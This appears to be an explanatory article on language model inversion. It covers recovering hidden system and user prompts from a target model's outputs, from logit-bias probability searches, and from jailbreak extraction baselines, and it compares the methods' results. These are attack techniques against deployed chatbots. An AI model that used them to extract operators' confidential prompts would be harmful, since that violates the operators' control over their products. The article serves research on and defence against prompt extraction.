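# Reconstructing hidden prompts from sampled output text alone

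## What a text-only inverter sees and what it has to infer

Language model inversion is the attempt to reconstruct the hidden instructions behind a piece of machine-written text. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the problem under that name. Most chatbots follow instructions that their users never see, called a system prompt. For example, a company that builds a customer-service assistant writes a page or so about the assistant's role, and its software places that page before every message a customer types. The user prompt, which is the question or instruction a person types, can also be missing, as when somebody publishes a chatbot's answer without the question.

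The target model is the language model whose prompt somebody wants to recover. The inverter is the model or procedure that guesses the prompt from the target's outputs. Some inverters read numbers from inside the target model, but a text-only inverter has only the words that any user could copy off the screen. Much of the difficulty comes from how much information is lost when the target model produces those words.

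### How a model turns scores into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-2, the open Meta model used in much of the early work on inversion, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. At each step, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text produced so far. Exponentiating the scores and scaling the results to sum to one gives the next-token probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model computes new scores.

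A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the draw lands on an unlikely token. It divides every score before the exponential:

$$p_T(\text{token}) \propto \exp(\text{score}/T)$$

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Raising T to 1.5 flattens them to 56%, 29% and 15%, while lowering it to 0.5 gives the top token 87% and the last one under 2%. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so "temperature 0" means that the software always picks the token with the highest score. At that setting the same prompt should give the same text on every run. At higher settings two runs can pick different tokens at any point, and every later token then depends on different preceding text.

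Output text shows which token was sampled at each step. It doesn't show the probabilities of the other 31,999 tokens in the vocabulary, or how the chosen token's probability compared with theirs. Morris and colleagues describe levels of access to a commercial model, from the full list of probabilities, through the few highest ones or single values on request, down to text alone. Inverters with more access than text alone can use much more information. For example, the inverter in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and Morris, 2025) reads the probabilities across several steps of generation.

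### One hidden prompt run many times, or one hidden prefix with known questions

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, set out two versions of the task. In the user-prompt version, the inverter sees only n outputs, y₁ to yₙ, each from a separate run of the same prompt x. Their example is a multiple-choice question that asks the chat version of Llama-2 which of solar energy, wind energy and coal is nonrenewable. All three sampled outputs name coal and explain why it runs out. One begins "Of the options given", which is good evidence that the prompt contained options. Another calls coal option "(D)", but the prompt listed three options without letters, so an inverter that took this output literally would get the prompt wrong. None of the three outputs, as printed, mentions solar or wind energy. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the differences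 between such samples help an inverter.

In the system-prompt case, the hidden text x is a prefix, and each output responds to x together with a query uᵢ that the attacker knows, usually because the attacker typed it. Different queries bring out different parts of x. For example, a question about what the assistant is for will bring out different parts than a question about the weather. But each output also reflects the query, so the inverter has to infer which words come from x and which come from uᵢ.

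*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two cases but allows only one output for a hidden user prompt. The attacker is the last machine in a chain of computers that jointly run one model, and it sees each answer once.

Neither version involves asking the target model to reveal its instructions. That is a different attack, usually called jailbreaking or adversarial extraction, and it works only if the model complies. Safety training, an extra instruction not to disclose the prompt, or a filter on incoming messages can all stop it, and Zhang and colleagues note that it is unavailable where a product limits users to a fixed menu of questions. Inference from ordinary outputs gives a filter nothing unusual to catch, but the inverter can work only with whatever traces the prompt leaves in those outputs.

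### The problem as Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule puts the task in one line. For a hidden user prompt,

$$p(x \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \propto p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x)$$

and for a hidden system prompt with known queries,

$$p(x \mid y_1,\dots,y_n,u_1,\dots,u_n) \propto p(x)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x,u_i)$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each candidate prompt given the outputs. The factor p(x) is the prior, which is how common such a prompt is before any output is seen. The remaining factors are the likelihood, the probability that the target model would produce exactly these outputs from that candidate. Each of these factors is a product of next-token probabilities, one for every token of the output, and these probabilities depend on the sampling temperature.

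Multiplying over outputs assumes that the runs are independent once the prompt is fixed, which is right for separate calls to a model. It is wrong for sentences within a single reply. Zhang and colleagues collected their system-prompt outputs sixteen at a time, each batch from one conversation, so that the model would not repeat itself. The formula should treat such a batch as one long output. (It also assumes that whoever chose the queries had no inside knowledge of x.)

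Suppose there are two candidate prompts, A and B. B is a hundred times as common as A, but each output is twice as probable under A. The prior odds are 100 to 1 for B, and they halve with every output. After seven outputs A is more likely, because 2⁷ is 128. If each output is equally probable under both prompts, the odds stay at 100 to 1 however many outputs there are.

Without a prior, a search for the hidden prompt can return gibberish. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) took 371 question-and-answer pairs and searched for questions that would make a small open model give each answer. They had the model's weights, so they could compute the likelihood directly. A search on likelihood alone found gibberish strings that made the answer more probable than the real question did. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", the string included "accused", "Plantae.VERSION" and "Batman".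 Their own method samples from the full posterior, using the model's probability for the question text as the prior. For the same answer, it produced a clumsy but readable question about the most professional racing driver of the century. In 329 of the 371 cases, a judging model rated this method's question the most plausible of those from four methods.

One of the competing methods included the prior but still returned gibberish when its search began from random tokens, so the right formula is not enough if the search cannot find good candidates. A prior also favours text that people are likely to write, which can still differ from the actual prompt. The readable question about Vettel, for example, was not the original, which asked who won the 2018 French Grand Prix.

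An outsider facing a commercial chatbot cannot compute these products, because the likelihood requires the target model's probabilities. Trying every candidate is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows around 10⁹⁰ prompts of length twenty. Researchers usually train an inverter instead. They run many known prompts through a target model, collect the outputs, and fit a second model to assign the highest possible probability to the true prompt given its outputs. On average that probability is highest when the fitted model reproduces the posterior, so training approximates Bayes' rule without anyone writing down the likelihood or the prior. The likelihood comes from the target model's behaviour on the training prompts, and the prior is the mix of prompts the researchers chose. Li and Klabjan (2024), in *Reverse Prompt Engineering*, noticed that an inverter trained on system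 prompts of one uniform format kept returning guesses in that format, and they suspected that the training data was the cause.

### Why the exact prompt can be out of reach

Ye and colleagues give the shortest example: "3-1" and "1+1" both yield "2". If the target model replies with the bare digit each time, the likelihood is the same for both prompts and only the prior can choose between them. A thousand more outputs would not help. If the two prompts were equally common, the best possible inverter would be right half the time, and no cleverness in its design could raise that figure. (A chattier model that wrote out "1+1 = 2" would give the game away, so the difficulty belongs to the model's style of answering as much as to the prompts.)

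Different prompts can produce the same answer, and longer answers help less than one might hope. In examples from Nando Tezoh and colleagues, two real questions are paired with the answer "Sebastian Vettel", one about that French Grand Prix and one about the youngest Formula 1 champion. Vettel did not win the race, but an inverter has to work from the answer the model gave. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, describe the relation between prompts and responses as many-to-many, and define the goal of inversion as finding any prompt whose response comes within some tolerance of the one observed. For a page of advice on finding out competitors' pricing strategies, their inverter produced seven candidate prompts. The third was the original, word for word, but nothing in the list distinguishes it from the other six.

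A prompt can also contain text that never affects the outputs anyone collects. Zhang and colleagues imagine a system prompt that tells the model to act as a historian, but to become a futuristic technologist if the user types the word "CHANGE". An attacker who never types that word will see only the historian. Prompts with and without the second instruction fit those replies about equally well, and the shorter one is the more natural guess. A query containing "CHANGE" would distinguish the two prompts, but the attacker has no reason to think of it.

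### Five ways to score a guess

Since perfect recovery is often too much to ask, researchers score guesses on several scales, all running from 0 to 100.

- Exact match is the share of prompts that the inverter recovers word for word.
- BLEU measures overlap in short word sequences between the guess and the true prompt, with a penalty for guesses that are too short.
- Token F1 balances the share of the guess's tokens that belong to the true prompt against the share of the true prompt's tokens that turn up in the guess, in any order.
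- Cosine similarity measures closeness of meaning: an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, times 100.
- A judge's verdict is the share of guesses for which another language model agrees that the guess and the true prompt would probably produce similar outputs.

Scores for the same reconstruction can vary widely by metric, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' examples. The true prompt was "Who is the Japanese god of the sea?" and the inverter returned "What is the name of the Japanese god of the sea in Shinto?" The reconstruction preserves the meaning, but its exact match score is zero. Counting whole words, its token F1 is 67 and its BLEU is about 41.

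A word-for-word recovery scores 100 on token F1, so average token F1 cannot be lower than the exact-match rate. Yet Suhail and colleagues report 64.8 for exact match and 63.6 for token F1 on the same test, and exact match is also higher than token F1 for the rival methods they ran. They must be computing at least one of the two metrics in an unusual way, so their figures are not comparable with those from other papers.

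The judge's verdict is erratic in practice, although it seems like the measure an attacker would care about most, since someone who wants to copy a product needs a prompt that behaves like the original. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair of prompts by answering yes, no or unclear, and counted the yeses. On one collection of role-playing system prompts, further training on 50 examples raised their inverter's cosine similarity from 83.9 to 92.0, while the share of yeses fell from 77.2 to 54.5. They attribute the drop to the judge, which often rejected pairs of prompts that were nearly the same.

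They therefore rely on cosine similarity, as do Li and Klabjan, but the score depends on which embedding model is used. Li and Klabjan, whose method has a general language model propose and refine the guesses, scored the same recovered prompts with two OpenAI embedding models. The older one, text-embedding-ada-002, gave 90.1, while the newer text-embedding-3-large gave 71.2.

The cosine scale also doesn't start near zero. When Morris and colleagues had GPT-3.5 guess prompts from a handful of examples, the guesses shared almost no phrasing with the true prompts (a BLEU of 4) but still scored 77.9 under the older embedding. Ye and colleagues used a third embedding model, text-embedding-3-small, to score the inverter of Zhang and colleagues, whose guesses got almost the same cosine score, 77.1, with a BLEU of 35. The two experiments used different prompts, so the comparison is rough, but a score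 of 77 can be a failure in one paper and a fairly good result in another.

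## The first prompt inverters of 2023 and their text-only variant

In November 2023, Morris and colleagues at Cornell University asked how much of a hidden prompt they could recover using only the target model's probabilities for the first token after the prompt. Their main inverter took these probabilities as input, rather than generated text. They also trained an inverter on sampled text, but only as a baseline.

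*Language Model Inversion* drew partly on computer vision research that had rebuilt images from a classifier's output scores. To check whether language models' outputs keep similar traces of their input, the paper used GPT-4 to replace one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a synonym. It then compared Llama-2's next-token probabilities with and without the swap, at growing distances from the changed word. The KL divergence, a measure of difference that likely tokens dominate, fell towards zero with distance, but a bit-by-bit comparison of the stored 16-bit numbers still showed differences. The early word was still affecting the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never output.

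### logit2text

Later papers call the probability-based inverter logit2text. Its core is T5, a Google model with an encoder for an input sequence and a decoder that writes an output sequence. T5 normally takes in text as a list of embeddings, 768 numbers for each token, so the 32,000 probabilities have to be put into that form. Morris and colleagues take the logarithm of each probability and cut the list into 42 blocks of 768, filling up the last block with zeros. A small neural network for each block then turns it into a pseudo-embedding:

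$$c_i = \mathrm{MLP}_i\big(\log v_{768(i-1)+1\,:\,768i}\big), \qquad i = 1,\dots,42$$

T5 processes the 42 pseudo-embeddings as though they were a sentence of 42 tokens, and its decoder generates a prompt. In a smaller version of the experiment, reducing the vector to fewer dimensions beforehand, instead of keeping all its numbers, lowered BLEU from 38.5 to 4.1.

The training set, Instructions-2M, contains 2.33 million prompts from public collections, each capped at 64 tokens. When the target was the base version of Llama-2 7B, logit2text reached a BLEU of 59.2, a token F1 of 77.8 and an exact-match rate of 26.6% on held-out prompts from the same set. When the target was the chat version, it recovered 23.4% of the prompts exactly.

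The paper's two published abstracts give different rates of exact recovery. Morris and colleagues report 27%, the base-model result, in the preprint, but 23% on the website of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the paper. The 23% matches the chat model's rate, but the BLEU and token F1 in the same abstract don't match the chat model's scores, so it may be left over from an earlier draft. The error bars imply a test of about 250 prompts, and four percentage points is not a large difference at that size.

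Wrong guesses often got only specific details wrong. For a prompt asking whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*, the reconstruction kept nearly the same structure but substituted J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. In a separate test with personal details planted in the prompts, Morris and colleagues recovered the right country in 76 to 87% of cases and the right surname in under 2%.

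The inverter also performed worse on target models and types of prompts it hadn't been trained for. Token F1 fell from 78 to 55 when the base-model inverter was applied to the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, and exact recovery fell to about 10% on a collection of coding prompts.

### Rebuilding the probabilities when an API returns less

Few outsiders can see all 32,000 probabilities. Programs reach a commercial model through an application programming interface (API), and one well-known API of the time returned either sampled text or the five highest log-probabilities. Five values are next to useless on their own. When Morris and colleagues retrained a small inverter on only the highest k probabilities, BLEU was 38.5 with all 32,000, 21.4 with the top 1,000 and 4.6 with the top 10. The top 1,000 tokens held 98% of the probability on average, so leaving out the last 2% cost nearly half the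 score. (Individual unlikely tokens aren't especially informative. When they deleted entries from the input instead, the smallest probabilities helped only slightly more than a random selection of the same size, and reconstruction stayed poor until almost the whole vector was back.)

An attacker can fill in the missing values if the API accepts a logit bias, which is a number that the user adds to the score of a chosen token. Suppose the API also returns the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. The attacker adds a bias b large enough to push token i into view, and the API returns a raised probability p′. The original probability follows from

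$$p_i = \frac{p'_i}{p'_i + e^{b}(1-p'_i)}$$

For example, if a bias of 10 raises a token's probability to 50%, its original probability was about 0.0045%. Finlayson writes in *Obtaining logprobs from an LLM API* that this approach takes one call per vocabulary token, and a similar method from Morris and colleagues needs the same number. For Llama-2, that is about 32,000 calls to learn the probabilities at a single position.

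When the API returns only text, logit bias still works but takes more calls. The attacker sets the temperature to 0 and looks for the smallest bias that makes token i the output. That bias equals the gap between the top score and the score of token i. If the gap is 7.3, a bias of 4 leaves the output unchanged and a bias of 8 changes it. The attacker then tries 6, 7 and 7.5, halving the interval with every call. Once the gaps for all tokens are known, exponentiating and rescaling gives the full set of probabilities. The number of calls is the size of the vocabulary times the number of bits of precision, so ten bits would take 320,000 calls for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also mention hundreds of thousands of queries for one prompt.

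Sampling is the only one of these routes that works without logit bias. The attacker runs the same hidden prompt N times, looks at the first token of each output and counts. If token i turns up cᵢ times, its estimated probability and the typical relative error are

$$\hat p_i = \frac{c_i}{N}, \qquad \text{relative error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N p_i}}$$

A thousand runs are enough to measure the probability of a 10% token to within about a tenth of its value, but measuring unlikely tokens this way is impractical. If the 31,000 tokens outside the top 1,000 share 2% of the probability, each has on average a chance of about 1 in 1.5 million. The attacker would need about 1.5 million runs to see such a token once, and about 150 million to measure it as precisely as the 10% token. Because logit2text works on logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the attacker also has to make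 up a value for any token with a count of zero.

Morris and colleagues compared sampling with the logit-bias search on a local copy of Llama-2 that imitated a restricted API. The search produced useful probabilities in fewer queries, as expected from the arithmetic. They write in their introduction that text output is enough to recover the probabilities and reconstruct the prompt. This is true in principle, but the search also required control over the model's scores. Chatbot users don't have that control, and an attacker who has only someone else's published answers can't rerun the prompt.

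Developers who use an API may also have lost some of this access. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* describes a different attack, which recovers one layer of a model's weights and also relies on full log-probabilities or logit bias. The attack worked on models from OpenAI and Google, and both companies then changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive.

Some providers discard the least likely tokens before sampling, so no number of runs will reveal those tokens' probabilities. Temperature is less of an obstacle, because an attacker who knows the temperature T can undo its effect by raising each estimated probability to the power T and rescaling. Morris and colleagues tested temperature as a defence and found that logit2text performed best at T = 1. However, they seem to have fed the altered probabilities to an inverter trained on unaltered ones, so part of the drop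 at other temperatures may come from that mismatch rather than from lost information.

### The inverter trained on text

The text-only variant doesn't use the probabilities. Morris and colleagues sampled outputs from Llama-2 7B Chat and trained a T5 model, the same size as the one in logit2text, to reconstruct the prompt from an output. They called the model a sample inverter, and Zhang and colleagues call the task "sample inversion". Morris and colleagues describe the input as a single output, but they don't report the temperature or the length of the outputs. They tested the inverter only on the chat model's outputs.

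Their results for the chat model are below. All the methods faced prompts from Instructions-2M.

| Method | What it works from | BLEU | Exact match | Token F1 | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit2text | all next-token probabilities | 58.3 | 23.4 | 75.8 | 93.6 |
| Sample inverter | sampled text | 25.6 | 0.0 | 65.1 | 90.2 |
| Best jailbreak | reply to a request for the prompt | 14.9 | 0.0 | 32.9 | 82.0 |
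| GPT-4 with examples | about 100 likely tokens and their scores | 6.1 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with examples | about 100 likely tokens and their scores | 4.0 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 77.9 |

Morris and colleagues refer to the "failure" of sample inversion, which fits its exact-match score of zero but not its token F1 of 65. If this test also used about 250 prompts, the true exact-match rate was probably below 1.2%. The sample inverter found most of the right words but arranged them differently from the original, which is why it lost far more ground on BLEU than on token F1.

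One of their examples suggests why, since the output "Bogota" fits "What is the capital of Colombia?" and "Name Colombia's capital city" equally well. The next-token probabilities right after the prompt are more sensitive to its wording. In all seven randomly selected reconstructions that Morris and colleagues show, logit2text correctly recovered whether the prompt ended in a punctuation mark.

The two GPT baselines were prompted to guess from next-token scores rather than output text. Each received three worked examples and then a list of about 100 likely next tokens, with scores adjusted to play down words that are common everywhere. The table therefore has no result for a general language model guessing the question from an ordinary answer, which is the obvious thing for an attacker to try. The baselines' poor results may also be due more to the input than to GPT-4. In the small-scale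 experiment, an inverter trained for the task got a BLEU of only 8.0 and a token F1 of 21.5 from the top 100 probabilities. The prompts and settings differed, so the comparison is loose, but a hundred probabilities at one position may not contain much information.

Jailbreaking also uses only output text. Against the base model, the best of 20 jailbreak strings extracted 36.5% of prompts word for word, compared with 26.6% for logit2text. The 36.5% overstates how well jailbreaking works, because Morris and colleagues picked the best string after scoring all 20 on the test prompts. The average string extracted 5.4%. Against the chat model, which was instructed not to reveal its prompt, no string extracted any prompt exactly, and the sample inverter had twice the token F1 of the best jailbreak string.

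### How far the 2023 results favoured probabilities

Given this evidence, it was reasonable at the end of 2023 to think that output text revealed a prompt's subject and much of its vocabulary, while probabilities revealed its wording. Morris and colleagues concluded that they could extract more usable information from the probabilities than from the outputs alone. Their results support this for one probability vector compared with one output, with T5 as the inverter.

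The vector can also hold far more information than a token of text. A vector of 32,000 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 512,000 bits. One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can convey at most 15 bits, and usually conveys far fewer, because most words in an answer are predictable once the subject is clear. Still, a prompt of 64 tokens can contain at most 960 bits, so the text only has to supply enough evidence about the prompt, which takes far less than the vector's full capacity. An attacker who can rerun the prompt can collect more evidence.

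Morris and colleagues advised providers that the only foolproof protection was to return text alone and set the temperature to 0. Without logit bias, this stops anyone from estimating probabilities by sampling, because every run gives the same text. But it doesn't stop an inverter that works from the text itself. Their sample inverter had a token F1 of 65, and at one point they describe its inputs as the model's most likely outputs, which is what temperature 0 produces. If that description is right, the recommended setting would hide a prompt's exact wording much better than its content.

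Higher scores were possible with both probabilities and text as input. In the small-scale experiment, replacing the smallest T5 with a larger one raised BLEU from 38.5 to 47.8 with the same probabilities. Nazir and colleagues later reported exact recovery rates 2 to 3.5 times higher than those of earlier probability-based methods. With text, nobody had yet varied the number of outputs. Six months after the first paper, Zhang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on it, trained a T5 model of the same size on 64 outputs per hidden prompt.

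## Training an inverter on many outputs of the same prompt

The 2023 text inverter recovered none of its test prompts word for word. Zhang and colleagues released a successor, output2prompt, in May 2024 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. From the outputs of the same chat version of Llama-2 7B, output2prompt recovered 21.1% of prompts exactly and achieved a BLEU score of 56.8, compared with 25.6 for the older inverter. Both inverters are T5 models of the same size, and both were tested on prompts from Instructions-2M. The main change is that output2prompt uses 64 outputs for each hidden prompt. Other settings, such as temperature and output length, may also have changed, so the extra outputs may not explain the whole gain.

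### From 30,000 prompts to a trained inverter

Zhang and colleagues drew 30,000 prompts at random from Instructions-2M for training and 1,000 for testing. They ran each prompt through the target model 64 times, using a temperature of 1.5 to keep the outputs from all being identical. They kept at most 64 tokens of each output from the chat model and 32 from the base model, so the inverter receives only the opening sentences of a long answer.

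The training set has only 30,000 prompts, but with 64 outputs per prompt it contains 1.92 million outputs, not far short of the 2.33 million probability vectors used for logit2text. An attacker who pays for each call to a commercial model would need to budget for all 1.92 million.

The inverter is T5-base, which has 222 million parameters across its encoder and decoder. The encoder turns each token of the outputs into a vector of 768 numbers that describes the token in its context. The decoder then generates the guessed prompt one token at a time. At each step it assigns a weight to each of the encoder's vectors and takes their weighted sum, an operation called cross-attention. This lets the decoder draw on different outputs for different words of the prompt.

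Training adjusts T5's parameters, θ, to raise the probability of the true prompt x given its outputs. The logarithm of that probability is a sum over the prompt's tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(x \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) = \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1},\, y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

Zhang and colleagues went through the 30,000 prompts three times. At test time the decoder picks the likeliest token at every step, so one set of outputs gives one guess. (It isn't always the most probable prompt overall, because a token that is likeliest early on can lead to a poor continuation.)

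Zhang and colleagues trained a separate inverter for the base version of Llama-2 7B, which did better than the one for the chat version. It recovered 41.0% of prompts exactly, with a BLEU of 67.7, even though the base model's outputs were half as long. They conclude that the base model's outputs leak more about the prompt. A plausible reason is that a base model continues the text it receives, often in the same format, while a chat model answers it. Cosine similarity was 96.7 for both models despite the doubling in exact recoveries, so near the top of its range this measure can miss large differences in exact recovery.

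### Encoding the outputs one at a time

The simplest way to give T5 many outputs is to join them into one long text and encode that:

$$h = \mathrm{Encoder}(y_1 \oplus y_2 \oplus \dots \oplus y_n)$$

The symbol ⊕ means placing one sequence after another, and h is the full set of vectors that the decoder receives. Self-attention in the encoder computes a weight for every pair of tokens, including pairs from different outputs. With n outputs of l tokens each, there are (nl)² = n²l² pairs. The memory for the weights grows at the same rate, so doubling the number of outputs quadruples it.

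Output2prompt instead encodes each output by itself and joins the resulting vectors:

$$h_{\text{sparse}} = \mathrm{Encoder}(y_1) \oplus \mathrm{Encoder}(y_2) \oplus \dots \oplus \mathrm{Encoder}(y_n)$$

Each output now needs weights for only its own l² pairs, which makes nl² for all of them. The ratio between the two schemes is

$$\frac{n^2l^2}{n\,l^2} = n$$

For 16 outputs of 64 tokens each, joint encoding involves 1,024² = 1,048,576 token pairs, while separate encoding involves 16 × 64² = 65,536, a sixteenth as many. For the 64 outputs in the main experiment, separate encoding would involve a sixty-fourth as many pairs as joint encoding. The decoder receives the same number of vectors either way.

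Total memory fell by less than these ratios because attention weights are only part of what a training run stores, and the rest, such as the parameters, doesn't shrink. In a test with 16 outputs per prompt, joint encoding took 29.6 GB of graphics memory and separate encoding took 7.4 GB, a quarter as much. The two measurements would fit about 5.9 GB of fixed memory plus attention memory that drops from 23.7 GB to 1.5 GB.

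Separate encoding also made training faster. On an Nvidia A40, a graphics processor with 48 GB of memory, joint encoding processed 1.22 training prompts a second and could fit only one at a time. Separate encoding processed 4.98 prompts a second one at a time, and 6 a second in batches of ten. Joint encoding of 128 outputs would not fit in the card's memory.

Zhang and colleagues report a training time of four hours per model on one A40. This is consistent with their measured speed of 6 prompts a second, at which three passes through 30,000 prompts take 4.2 hours. But they measured that speed with 16 outputs per prompt. A full run with 64 outputs may have taken longer because the encoder has four times as much text to process.

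Researchers in question answering had used the same arrangement as the sparse encoder for several years before Zhang and colleagues described it as new. *A Memory Efficient Baseline for Open Domain Question Answering* (2020) describes Fusion-in-Decoder, a model by Izacard and Grave that answers a question from several retrieved passages. It encodes each passage separately together with the question, joins the vectors, and has a decoder write the answer. Like Zhang and colleagues' inverter, it starts from T5. *Modeling Multi-hop Question Answering as Single Sequence Prediction* (2022) gives the same reason as Zhang and colleagues for encoding inputs separately, which is that the computation for attention over all of them at once grows with the square of their combined length. Zhang and colleagues' contribution was to apply the arrangement to prompt inversion, with sampled outputs in place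 of passages.

This design also ignores the order of its inputs. *Context Quality Matters in Training Fusion-in-Decoder for Extractive Open-Domain Question Answering* (2024) explains that the encoder isn't given a passage's position in the list, so reordering the passages doesn't change the prediction. That suits repeated runs of one prompt, because the product in Bayes' rule is the same in any order. An inverter that read the outputs as one long text would have to learn from its training data that their order doesn't matter.

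### What separate encoding might lose, and why averaging did worse

Zhang and colleagues expected attention between outputs to add little, because each output comes from an independent run. This would be true of an ideal inverter, which could assess each output alone and combine the evidence at the end, since Bayes' rule multiplies one likelihood per output. But a real encoder has only a limited number of vectors for each output and must fill them without information from the other 63. A detail that seems unimportant in one output might matter if several others contain it too.

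Joint and separate encoding produced nearly identical training loss curves over one pass through the training data with 16 outputs per prompt. This loss measures how low a probability the inverter assigns to the true prompts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that separate encoding maintains accuracy, but they report no BLEU or exact-match scores for joint encoding, so the test could have missed a small difference in the recovered prompts. Separate encoding is still the better choice for someone with a single graphics card, because it uses less memory, which leaves room for more outputs.

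Zhang and colleagues also tried averaging the encodings instead of joining them:

$$h_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Encoder}(y_i)$$

Averaging combines the vectors at each token position across outputs, so the fifth-token vectors from all the outputs become one vector. With 16 outputs of 64 tokens, the decoder receives 64 vectors instead of 1,024. The training loss was clearly higher than for the other two methods. Zhang and colleagues give no BLEU or exact-match score for averaging either, so its effect on prompt recovery is unknown.

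The poor result suggests that much of the useful evidence is in particular words of particular outputs. In the multiple-choice question about nonrenewable resources, one answer began with "Of the options given", which reveals that the prompt contained options. If the encoder's vectors are joined, the decoder can put most of its weight on that phrase. After averaging over 16 outputs, the phrase contributes only a sixteenth of each vector, mixed with the words at the same positions in the other 15 outputs.

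Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the outputs contain different evidence, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Sixteen answers could all mention the options, each at a different point in the text, and a position-by-position average would still blur them. Averaging could work in principle, since the logarithms of the likelihoods in Bayes' rule add. But the encoder would have to arrange its vectors so that each position held the same kind of evidence for every output, and T5's original training on ordinary text didn't reward this.

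Ye and colleagues' later inverter also encodes outputs separately when given several. They cite the finding that attention between outputs brings little gain, and they did not retest it in their main experiments.

### One recovered prompt in detail

One test prompt asked the target model whether to clean a dirty pan by leaving it in soapy water for a few hours and then scrubbing it, or by scrubbing it immediately with a dry towel. From the chat model's outputs, output2prompt returned a question asking which method was most appropriate for cleaning a dirty pan, but it listed the soaking method as both choices, in exactly the original words.

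The reconstruction keeps the task, the multiple-choice form and all 14 words of the first method. It loses the labels "Method 1" and "Method 2", the wording of the opening instruction and the entire second method. Both options are the same, so the recovered question no longer offers a choice. The reconstruction's token F1, counting whole words, is still about 64 because it recovers two-thirds of the original words.

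The inverter probably missed the towel because the chat model's answers contained too little about it. An answer that recommends soaking has to describe soaking, but it can leave out the rejected method or mention it only after the 64-token cut. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same inverter on answers from Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B Instruct, two other small chat models, the reconstructions included the dry towel. The inverter could therefore recover the second method when the outputs contained enough evidence of it.

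Other examples fit the same explanation. One prompt contained the app review "Nice Good apk", a question about whether the model would recommend the app to a friend given that review, and five possible answers. Output2prompt recovered all of it, including the review's odd phrasing, except for the answer "Yes". In another prompt, the task was to give the title of an article on IBM's plan to buy a company called Venetica. Output2prompt recovered both names and the market the companies competed in, but lost two details that are unnecessary in a title, the day of the announcement and IBM's home town of Armonk.

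Text from the outputs can also leak into the reconstructed prompt. One multiple-choice prompt asked where the speaker in an audio clip came from. The reconstruction included "(drumroll please)", which was not in the prompt and presumably came from one of the chat model's jokier answers. It also left out the last of the four options, "None of the above choices".

Zhang and colleagues say that output2prompt may not suit anyone who needs a prompt's exact text. They expect it to do badly on worked examples, which developers often include in a prompt to show the format they want. The answers may follow that format without repeating anything from the examples. Ye and colleagues found a related weakness in all the inversion methods they compared, which did worse on Self-Instruct and WizardLM, two collections whose prompts often add constraints on the reasoning or format of the answer.

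### The drop on unfamiliar prompts

The scores so far are for test prompts from the same collection as the training prompts. Zhang and colleagues also tested the inverter on two collections it was not trained on. ShareGPT contains prompts that people typed into ChatGPT and shared on a website. Unnatural Instructions contains tasks that text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, generated from a few seed examples. Each test used 400 prompts, with 64 outputs per prompt from the chat version of Llama-2 7B.

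Some tests followed a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, on prompts from the new collection. The number of these prompts is 100 per collection in the paper's text but 50 in its results table. The last column below shows the share of guesses that the GPT-4o judge accepted.

| Test prompts | Fine-tuning on the collection | BLEU | Token F1 | Cosine similarity | Judge's yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
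| Instructions-2M | none needed | 56.9 | 79.5 | 96.7 | 80.5 |
| ShareGPT | no | 2.5 | 29.5 | 84.2 | 42.3 |
| ShareGPT | yes | 7.5 | 42.9 | 88.8 | 40.8 |
| Unnatural Instructions | no | 4.4 | 36.0 | 83.3 | 54.6 |
| Unnatural Instructions | yes | 29.5 | 65.8 | 94.6 | 82.3 |

Without fine-tuning, BLEU fell from 56.9 to 2.5 on ShareGPT and 4.4 on Unnatural Instructions, and the inverter recovered almost no prompts exactly. The cosine similarities of 83 and 84 are weak evidence of accurate recovery, since GPT-3.5's poor guesses in the 2023 experiments scored 77.9.

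Changing the target model hurt the inverter's performance far less than drawing the hidden prompts from a different dataset. Without retraining, the inverter still scored a BLEU of 31 to 33 on outputs from GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B Instruct and Gemma 2B, as long as the hidden prompts came from Instructions-2M.

Much of what the inverter learned may therefore be the prior, meaning which prompts are common in Instructions-2M and how people phrase them. The fine-tuning results also suggest this. A few dozen examples can teach an inverter a dataset's usual phrasing. Tasks in Unnatural Instructions tend to open with a phrase such as "In this task, you are given", and after fine-tuning the reconstructions did too. BLEU rose to 29.5 and the judge's score to 82.3, slightly higher than on the original collection.

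ShareGPT has no such style to learn, because its prompts come from many people and range from pasted code to business plans. BLEU rose by only five points, and the judge's score fell from 42.3 to 40.8, a change well within the sampling error for 400 prompts. For one user's prompt about building a virtual reality app, the fine-tuned inverter returned a prompt beginning "I understand that you are working on a virtual reality app", which reads like the assistant's reply. It also changed a mention of users being filmed "while they are wearing the headset" to "while they are wet".

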